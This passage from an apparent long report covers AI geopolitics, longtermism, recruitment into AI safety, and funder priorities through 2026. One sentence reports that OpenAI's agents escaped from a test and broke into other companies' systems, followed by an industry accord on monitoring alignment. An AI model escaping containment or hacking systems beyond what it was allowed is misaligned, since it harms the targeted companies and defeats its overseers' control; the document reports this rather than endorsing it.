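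Sabotage might delay a rival by only a few months, particularly if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. If one nuclear power bombed another's data centre, the retaliation could kill far more people than the attack. A supporter can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, and that a treaty to restrain AI would also require governments to find out what their rivals are training. But that means MAIM needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty, with less trust between the countries that must accept it.

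Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* gave officials opposite advice. He expected a national project to make the United States safer, while *Superintelligence Strategy* predicted that one would invite sabotage and gave more weight to what a frightened rival would do.

### Rivalry and restraint in 2026

In July 2025 the White House called winning the AI race a national-security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the American delegation recommended "AI sovereignty" and rejected global governance, as the White House reported in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summits' names had also changed, from "Safety" in Britain to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in India.

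In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company would monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the process. The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

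By promising to monitor alignment, the companies that signed the accord accepted that their own systems might act against their wishes, a possibility Lutnick had left out. Unintended hacking had by then become a readily demonstrable risk. But the accord had no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and the signatories said only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

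Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had briefed the UN Security Council six days earlier. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. It is responsible for international peace, so a warning to its members presents AI as an international security problem rather than a national one.

In September the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

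After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Chinese state media gave a more general account in the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which reports that Xi called for the countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

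The rivalry continued through these talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to certain advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI while in Shenzhen. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions wouldn't stop either country from building superintelligence. The dialogue shows that rivals can discuss a shared danger, but neither government has yet agreed to slow AI development.

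### Secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some AI tests secret, since a detailed account of how a model helps make a weapon could help someone make it. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are doing their job. In September 2026, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release his administration's voluntary, confidential framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The signatories wanted the government to develop the framework openly, because the public could not otherwise know how officials reviewed the systems.

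Security concerns can also divide allies. Reports in 2026 claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The UK institute wrote that September that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He conceded that a country that relies on another's technology can't count on permanent access. If everyone shares the danger, Britain's larger team of testers also helps the United States, so it makes little sense to keep models from them.

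### Were longtermists promoting a cold war?

In 2023 an article in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* accused longtermists of pushing a new cold war with China. Critics could point to links between longtermist funding and American policy. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked on technology and national security in Joe Biden's White House, then led the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. In October 2022 Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

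This connection doesn't show that longtermism caused the policy. The administration justified the restrictions by citing China's military modernisation, and politicians in both parties had wanted a harder line on Chinese technology for years. Donald Trump had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in his first term. Many longtermists also regard war between great powers as one of the worst dangers to humanity's future, and the FTX Future Fund had listed relations between them among its areas of interest. The charge is more convincing as a claim about effects, because funders who pay for expertise on AI and China make it easier for officials to act on an existing rivalry, whatever the funders hope for.

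In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to extinction risks and away from current harms. They also thought licensing rules for the most advanced models would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors.

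Defenders can reply that Congress has long relied on such arrangements. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists there since 1973, and elected members still decide what to propose. Congress also needs people who understand AI, and a fellow who knows about biological weapons or cyberattacks is useful even to someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy. But a funder that chooses which experts to support influences the advice lawmakers hear, even without instructing the fellows. Knowing who paid helps others allow for that influence, but not determine whether the advice was wrong.

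*Politico* reported two months later that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This let Biden impose a safety requirement without a vote in Congress, but Trump didn't need a vote to revoke the order in January 2025 either.

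### When does a threat to the nation justify a race?

Security arguments clearly reach people whom moral philosophy doesn't. They have given governments a reason to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and these tests are useful even if AI never threatens human survival. Like Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case to governments, security arguments require officials only to protect the citizens they already serve. They may also make an AI race more likely, depending on which dangers officials treat as security threats.

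Suppose that by racing to superintelligence, a government would cut the chance that a hostile rival gets there first by 30 percentage points, but its haste would raise the chance of human extinction by 5 points. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival's victory would be more than a sixth as bad as extinction (5 ÷ 30). An official who ignores the risk of losing control of the AI would count only the 30-point benefit, and so would always choose to race.

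Someone who counts only living people might well refuse to accept a 5-point increase in the risk of extinction to stop a rival from winning, since most people would much rather live under a hostile superpower than die. A longtermist could go either way. Greaves and MacAskill feared that a dictator with superintelligent AI could set up a regime that lasts as long as civilisation. A longtermist who expects a rival to do this may think its victory nearly as bad as extinction, and would then consider the added risk worth taking. Appealing to future generations therefore doesn't always discourage racing, and in this case it strengthens the argument for a race.

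## Can researchers be recruited without effective altruism or longtermism?

AI safety needs people who will work on it for years, as well as officials who handle it as one duty among many. For about a decade, recruiters within effective altruism looked for such long-term workers by teaching newcomers the movement's principles and then longtermism. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded this recruiting, came to think the approach was losing people who could have helped.

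### Zabel's memo

Zabel wrote *EA and Longtermism* as a memo for a July 2022 retreat and published it in June 2023. She presented the argument as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position, and addressed the memo to effective altruists whose first priority was reducing existential risk.

Many of them had joined effective altruism because they cared about others and liked quantitative reasoning, and then encountered arguments about the far future. By 2022 most were worried mainly about dangers they expected soon. Zabel thought people no longer had to accept effective altruism or longtermism to see why those dangers mattered, yet recruiters still taught newcomers these ideas first. She asked readers to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and hearing for the first time that an existential risk might be close. She doubted they would choose to recruit helpers by teaching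 moral philosophy.

She suspected that some potential recruits found the ideas "too utilitarian or philosophical" and might nod along, then take up something that excited them more. The word "longtermism" also made people think of sustainability and remote problems, which was misleading if transformative technology was near. Her alternative resembled the pitch Nanda had published that February. Recruiters would tell people that they and their loved ones "might literally die" because a small group was being reckless with technology, and that trying to stop this is good and noble. Popular films and novels are full of people saving the world, so the idea needs little explanation.

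Zabel thought this approach would have been harder to defend ten years earlier. Since then AI had visibly improved, and more credible people had made the case for concern about alignment. Covid-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to believe in and shown that respected institutions could handle a crisis badly.

Zabel also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while fairly confident that they would end up somewhere more specific. Newcomers who wanted an accessible way to do good could feel let down when they found a community preoccupied with existential risk. Some people working on global health and animal welfare thought this focus was hurting their reputations and crowding them out of the movement's events. Zabel also saw a reason for optimism in those two causes, where people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work.

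She recommended more courses, books, events and organisations about existential risk or AI safety, and a "medium-sized reallocation" of effort away from effective altruism for a few years. She still wanted to keep the effective altruism route strong, and was unsure whether existential risk needed a separate forum.

Zabel also gave evidence against her view. A surprisingly large share of people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through effective altruism, even allowing for how heavily recruiters had relied on it. Many others had come through the rationality community, a group that gathers on LessWrong and is interested in better reasoning. She knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had joined because of the existential-risk message alone, though this seemed less true in 2023 than in 2022.

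Comparing the two messages also requires figures for how many people heard each one, which Zabel did not give. Suppose 10,000 students hear about effective altruism and 100 of them go into AI safety, while 500 students hear only about AI risk and 10 of them do. Effective altruism would then have supplied ten times as many recruits, even though the students who heard only about AI risk were twice as likely to enter the field.

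### What if the evidence changes?

Ollie Base of the Centre for Effective Altruism agreed with most of the memo but worried about settling on one pitch. He suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply urged people to give to effective charities, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI.

In a related objection, Jelle Donders argued that people looking for the most useful thing to do will take existential risk seriously for as long as it deserves priority, but people who joined only to reduce it have no similar reason to consider other causes. Donders feared that a movement built on one cause could become "more culty/dogmatic", and that its members might compare causes less and understand the assumptions behind their own less well.

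Zabel thought new evidence was unlikely to make existential risk a bad focus. But she could imagine the wellbeing of digital minds coming to matter more than preventing misalignment, and the two aims conflicting. A recruit who cared only about survival would then be less useful, from her point of view, than one who shared her values. This matters more when hiring a grantmaker or research director, who decides what others work on, than when hiring an engineer to find flaws in a particular system.

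Nick Laing doubted that fear of extinction could keep people committed. He argued that lasting movements, such as the civil rights movement, had a developed philosophy behind them, and he expected many people to agree that extinction was bad without devoting their lives to preventing it. He suggested that someone test this by starting a group against existential risk without drawing on effective altruists. The open letters of 2025 and 2026 have since attracted many signatures from outside effective altruism, but signing a letter requires much less commitment than the careers Laing was asking about.

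David Nash thought even "existential risk" was too general. He believed more people were interested in AI safety or biosecurity specifically, especially senior professionals who already work on AI or biology. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who is not a longtermist, went further and was willing to hire talented people who worked on the problems because "it's math and it's interesting". She has made reducing existential risk from AI her life's mission, which shows that serious commitment does not require longtermism.

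### Do longtermists think harder about extreme futures?

In 2025, a reader gave a different defence of longtermist recruiting in the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*. The reader accepted that people can do excellent AI safety work without being longtermists, but thought longtermists made up "the bulk" of those who try to think clearly about how wild the future could be. The reader thought this habit often makes safety work more useful, and that other people's research could often have achieved much more if they had thought concretely about extreme scenarios. The same discussion included a claim that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the leading technical researchers.

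The post's author replied that talk of longtermism might also have driven away capable people who are less interested in philosophy. She thought there was a 10–40% chance that this had happened.

The commenter's observation could be accurate even if longtermism isn't the cause. People who enjoy imagining extreme futures are more likely to read Bostrom, and they might have thought just as concretely about AI if they had never heard of him. Recruiters could also look directly for people who think this way. The commenter suggested a competition in which people take *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, and write a different continuation from the point where they disagree. Entrants would have to think hard about what AI systems might do over the next few years, without needing any opinion about future generations.

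### Who works on AI safety?

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 active effective altruists. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, both groups valued compassion highly and tradition very little, but the effective altruists valued compassion more than the researchers did and liberty less. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the researchers and two to one among the effective altruists.

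Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although they had predicted that more than 40% would. They also rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. In a comment on the results, Rethink Priorities objected that AI risk came only slightly behind global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare in its own, much larger surveys, and that the most engaged members favoured longtermist causes. AE Studio left technical alignment researchers, the members most likely to rank AI first, out of its effective altruist sample, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a recruiter who starts with effective altruism is introducing people to a movement divided over AI.

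AE Studio measured the researchers' values and personalities, which are poor evidence of why they entered the field. For example, both groups tended to prefer a larger sum of money later to a smaller one now. AE Studio considered this consistent with longtermism, but someone can be patient about their own savings without caring about people in the distant future. AE Studio also found nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so it probably missed many researchers who rarely use either site.

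*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments, eight thought it was too insular, and four thought its members deferred too readily to a few leading thinkers. Two complained about jargon such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)", a term for the probability of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, claimed that people had developed longtermism "basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause". Her account doesn't fit the early history well, since Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" named no particular danger.

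The interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions and couldn't get anyone from MIRI, so these numbers don't show how common each complaint is. They still weaken Donders's argument, because much of the field had come from effective altruism and the rationality community, and a wider philosophy had evidently not prevented deference and insularity there.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) seek to explain how this culture maintains itself. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this community through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group,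 reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and follows safety research on the community's forums.

If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a new recruitment message will change less than Zabel hoped. A student who joins out of fear for their own life will still read the same forums, learn from the same forecasts and get advice from the same people. To bring in a different way of thinking, the field would probably have to give recruits other places to learn and publish. But Ahmed and colleagues studied the places where this community gathers, so they could not measure how many safety researchers work outside it.

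### What training programmes can tell us

MATS, a research fellowship, has moved towards the kind of label Nash preferred. In 2024, AE Studio still listed it as "SERI MATS", after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives its current name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", which describes a technical field without mentioning existential risk or effective altruism.

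In 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme.

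More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and they may have done less well than those who did. The true share who had published could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of the non-respondents had, to about 85%, if all of them had. A later survey in 2025 reached 123 alumni, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that it was voluntary and leaned heavily towards engaged and successful people.

*Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of 2022 participants in BlueDot Impact's introductory courses work full-time in AI safety, citing another analysis. Many of them may have been heading for the field already, so the figure is weak evidence of what the courses achieved.

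The people applying to these programmes can also change quickly. In a comment on AE Studio's results, MATS reported 4.6 male applicants for every woman in winter 2023–24 and 2.6 the following summer, so women's share rose from about 18% to 28%. A survey of established researchers in early 2024 may not reflect the motives of those who joined later.

### Machine-learning researchers

Recruiting machine-learning researchers directly has a good chance of working, because many already accept that their profession should study catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in the subject, two-thirds of them academics.

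| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The doubts in this table concern facts about AI, so a recruiter who dropped longtermism from the pitch would still have to answer them. The warning that "you and your loved ones" might die will do little to persuade someone who thinks AGI is too distant to worry about.

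Many respondents also knew little about the theory of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the tendency towards self-preservation that Häggström described. People who knew such concepts better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. Field concluded that some scepticism might come from unfamiliarity, but people who think a danger is exaggerated also have less reason to read about it.

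Field tested persuasion more directly by giving each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. Only 87 respondents reached the last part of the survey, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also took place before the incidents of 2026. Still, the result gives recruiters no reason to expect that one alarming article will change many opinions.

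According to Field, earlier interviews by Vael Gates with about 100 AI experts found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by their peers to philosophical material. This supports Zabel's worry about philosophy, but it suggests starting with a technical introduction rather than her appeal to loved ones.

Such researchers also need somewhere to publish that their colleagues respect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Two of FAR.AI's interviewees also wanted more contact with universities. They thought that sharing work mainly on LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum spread ideas quickly but led to less peer review and cut the field off from talent.

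### Policy and security careers

People who work in policy or computer security can contribute without adopting the movement's philosophy, and they are in high demand. In 2023, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. When they asked which groups AI safety should recruit more from, information-security experts came first. Respondents who worked on governance put serving policymakers second.

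The governance specialists also agreed much more strongly than the technical researchers that AI safety should include many more people who are "not into EA". One reason Zabel had given is that someone working on a problem in the US government may need to look respectable, which is harder in a community where others want to talk freely about insect sentience. A security engineer who protects an AI model from thieves can do the job just as well out of professional pride or patriotism.

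Training has not kept up with this demand. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the routes into technical jobs as strongly oriented towards producing researchers. Three of FAR.AI's interviewees thought the field had long underrated public support and policy. Jamie Bernardi attributed this partly to rationalists' distrust of governments, and Elmore thought people had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. If they are right, the kind of person the field recruited affected what it worked on.

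Recruits' motives matter more in policy work than in computer security, because they can determine whether an adviser favours a race with China. Recruiting for policy jobs by appealing only to national security could therefore strengthen the influence of people who want to develop AI faster.

### Work inside AI companies

AI companies depend least on any philosophy to recruit safety researchers, because they can offer a salary and an interesting problem. But their history shows that concern about AI risk doesn't always lead to caution. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, such concern played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five interviewees thought the companies' existence was probably bad. Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having been founded by people alarmed about climate change. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more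 good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention.

Three interviewees thought the field was too close to the companies. Safety researchers may want their employer to reach AGI first, and their contracts may limit what they can say, even after they leave. These pressures affect researchers whether or not they are longtermists. Longtermists may have a further reason to stay silent if they believe that keeping their influence could affect the whole future, though such high stakes may also be a reason to speak.

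People can work at an AI company and still want AI development to slow down. AE Studio's respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and more than 60% of the researchers surveyed supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They generally disagreed that alignment research and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive. Many company employees also signed "Pacing the Frontier", which they could do without being longtermists. Neither the survey nor the letter shows who would give up a job over safety, which would be a better test of commitment than an opinion.

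### How to find out whether motive matters

Most of the experts who answered Justen, Base and Li thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improves people's AI safety work. They credited it with better reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. They also said it could do harm, including by associating AI safety with cults and by sending promising researchers into abstract, unproductive work. A majority nevertheless thought that most organisations with an effective altruist brand should drop the brand if they hoped to contribute to AI safety, and that the top 20 universities should have separate student groups for the two subjects. Justen, Base and Li warned that their organisation was less likely to know experts with a low opinion of effective altruism.

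AE Studio's data are weak evidence that values affect the choice of research. People who were less patient about money were slightly more likely to favour theoretical work. The correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in opinions. AE Studio looked at many such relationships, so one of this size could easily be due to chance.

To get better evidence, a programme could ask applicants why they want to work on AI safety before it teaches them anything, since people who have spent a year in the field may remember their reasons differently. It could then compare people with similar skills but different motives over several years. Reviewers who didn't know the researchers' motives could judge the quality of their work. To track the direction of that work, the programme could record which problems people choose when they are free to decide, whether they change course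 when an approach fails, and whether they move into jobs that make AI more capable. Recording who changes course would also test Donders's fear of dogmatism.

To compare recruitment messages, researchers could randomly assign universities to hear about effective altruism, the danger to people now alive, or the technical problems alone. They would need to count everyone who heard each message as well as those who eventually took jobs. If 10% of the people who joined a course after one message later worked in AI safety, and 15% did after another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 690 people in each group, whereas the MATS survey had 72 respondents in total. Assigning whole universities rather than individuals would require more people, because students at the same university tend to resemble each other.

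## Did funding and work change as well?

A funder changes its priorities when it supports different kinds of project, divides its money differently between causes, or judges grants by a different standard, not when it simply gives more money to the same projects. AI safety has grown enormously since 2024, and some priorities have changed too. Funders mostly attribute those changes to the speed of AI progress and the money available, not to a new view of whose lives count.

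### Coefficient Giving's grants

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety and policy at under $30 million a year. In 2026, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to commit over $1 billion in a single year. The table combines totals from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* with figures for technical research from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). "Fieldbuilding" means training and recruiting people.

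| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |

Most of the growth in 2026 came late. In March, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time per dollar given. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

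Coefficient Giving also gave a larger share of its money to AI. Its giving to all causes grew by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, and the AI work in the table rose from roughly a quarter of its giving to about a third. However, biosecurity funding grew just as fast. The foundation gave AI $5.60 for every dollar it gave biosecurity in 2024, and $5.40 in 2025.

The balance had begun to shift earlier. Coefficient Giving wrote in its review of 2023 that a "chaotic macro environment" had led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. The change came at about the time the longtermist division got its new name. But the extra effort went to causes that longtermists already favoured, so it doesn't suggest that the foundation had lost interest in the far future.

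Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* covers Open Philanthropy's grants over a longer period and shows more money going to AI but about the same amount to other catastrophic risks. One commenter was surprised that funding for the other risks had held steady, since several organisations that study them had shrunk, including ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster. Jacco's breakdown leaves out other funders, and the grants database may have been missing half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. These gaps make it hard to tell how much AI's share grew, though the data are still reasonable evidence that it did.

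Global health then received much more funding in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the year's commitment to GiveWell's charities would rise from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had granted $418 million from all its donors in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) extended the increase to the rest of the global health and wellbeing portfolio.

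Coefficient Giving described its GiveWell grant as "a one-off surge", driven mainly by the funding it expected in future. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* links that expectation to wealth from AI companies, and reports that a belief in AI's potential to transform global health also influenced the decision. The grant therefore may not reflect a turn towards people alive today.

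### What the AI money buys

Technical research rose from 27% of the AI total in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave the practical reason that more capable AI systems had made it easier to run useful safety experiments. Researchers now lacked money and skilled people more than promising approaches, so the foundation invited proposals and made more than 200 technical grants. Both longtermists and people concerned only with those alive today could have approved of this.

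Many of the largest grants in 2026 went to organisations that the foundation already supported, and mostly expanded its existing funding. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, was to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four. The foundation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new organisation called Resolution for alignment research, which the foundation had already funded for a decade.

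Coefficient Giving wrote in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that its capacity-building team still worked on the same mix of AI and broader projects. Open Philanthropy had given a similar assurance about its renamed AI programme. A funder has reason to reassure its grantees, but the grants to Redwood and Epoch are consistent with what it said. Neither statement covers the 2023 renaming of the longtermist division.

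Coefficient Giving did change how it chooses grants. By 2026, a typical grant for catastrophic risks needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Claire Zabel, who had written the 2022 memo on recruitment, started a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years. Such a team will naturally prefer projects that produce results soon, whatever its members think about future generations.

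In global health, Coefficient Giving halved its funding threshold from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, so it will now fund projects that it expects to do half as much good per dollar as the previous minimum. Funders usually lower their thresholds when they have more to spend, because they fund the best projects first.

### Other funders

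The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety. Many of the numbers are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
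| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The compiler's $400 million for Coefficient Giving comes from adding up public grants in two of its funds, and is higher than the foundation's own figure of $351 million. The Longview forecast is twice the growth in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. Including smaller funders, the estimates total about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to 56%.

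The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the main new donor. By the time of the estimate, it had announced $130 million in AI grants for subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Few large AI safety funders support work on that last subject, and a longtermist would rarely prioritize it. The foundation's grants therefore broaden what the field funds, but this change comes from a new donor with its own interests rather than from a longtermist funder changing its views.

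The bulletin's compiler was struck by how few other large donors were new, writing that AI's much greater prominence "hasn't yet translated into lots of AI safety dollars" from new converts. Warnings about harm to people alive today may persuade donors who were unmoved by arguments about the far future, but any effect on large gifts was still small in mid-2026.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

In March 2025, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its top cause stayed the same, because it had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016.

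According to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours made this shift because its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms were settled, and thought they could help more people do so.

Readers interested in causes other than AI lost the most, because 80,000 Hours planned little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It also planned less work to build the effective altruism community. It kept its old articles online and still listed jobs outside AI, but applied a stricter standard to them. Staff would decide what to cover based on how much the work would help make AI go better. An article on AI and engineered pandemics could still qualify, but a new guide to careers in global health probably wouldn't.

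These are different projects and a different balance between causes, but 80,000 Hours answered "No — not at all" to the question of whether the decision reflected a change in values. It still aimed to do the most good "over the long term" and still considered concern for future generations useful for thinking about what AI might bring. The organisation could therefore have made this change on longtermist grounds, but someone who counted only living people could also have recommended it.

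A critic accused 80,000 Hours of "effectively saying the analysis is done". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people trying to do good have always needed an intermediate goal. This is a fair answer as long as the organisation keeps checking whether the goal is still right. 80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and planned to work out what evidence would show that it had gone wrong, such as new information about where AI was heading.

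### MacAskill's predictions

In a 2022 reply to Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill doubted that longtermists and people focused on the near term agreed about what to do. He thought any agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs" that could easily end as existential risk received more money and attention, which it has since received.

He described three ways in which recruiting people with existential risk alone could go wrong. The field might neglect other ways to improve the long-run future, such as stopping people from using aligned AI to make bad values permanent. Recruits who expected enormous benefits from AI might become accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. And if AI progress slowed, recruits might move on to other things, and those who had warned them might get a bad reputation. He gave no probabilities, so events can support or weaken these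 predictions but hardly refute them. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, has withdrawn from work on digital minds, which is relevant to his first prediction.

By late 2026, the best-known public statements by people inside AI companies supported slowing AI development or having the means to do so. More than 1,200 employees had signed a letter asking for those means, although many of them stood to gain from rapid progress. Amodei also called for a slower pace, although he had the kind of hopes for AI in medicine that MacAskill thought would turn people into accelerationists. But employees who wanted to go faster had no reason to sign the letter, and Amodei still wants his company to build the technology.

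People also moved towards faster AI development before the present-generation pitch became common. Some founders of the leading AI companies were already worried about AI risk, and Aschenbrenner worked for the explicitly longtermist Future Fund before he called for an American lead. Being introduced to AI risk through longtermism evidently doesn't prevent this shift. MacAskill noted that accelerationism was already common in Silicon Valley, so its popularity there today doesn't prove that the new pitch caused it.

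Someone excited about AI's benefits may still have good reason to fund safety. When Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme, it wrote that some of the most promising opportunities for donors might be in securing AI's benefits. But it thought most of the best ones were in preventing catastrophe, because markets neglect that work, competition leads developers to spend too little on it, and governments have been slow to respond. Companies can already make money from benefits such as a new cure, so an extra donation may achieve more by making AI safer. This reasoning persuades only people who take the risk seriously, though, and MacAskill was worried about those who come to think the risk is small.

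His prediction about accelerationists has little support so far, but nobody has tested it well. To do so, researchers would need to spend several years following people recruited with different pitches and asking them whether they wanted AI to speed up or slow down. The surveys of AI safety workers described earlier didn't do this.

MacAskill's other prediction depended on AI progress slowing considerably within ten years, which had not happened by late 2026. Berger wrote in his letter that he had started each of the last few years half-expecting a slowdown, but by March 2026 he had come to see continued fast progress as the default. He cited measures of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which seemed to be rising faster, but warned that extrapolating from recent success is how bubbles form.

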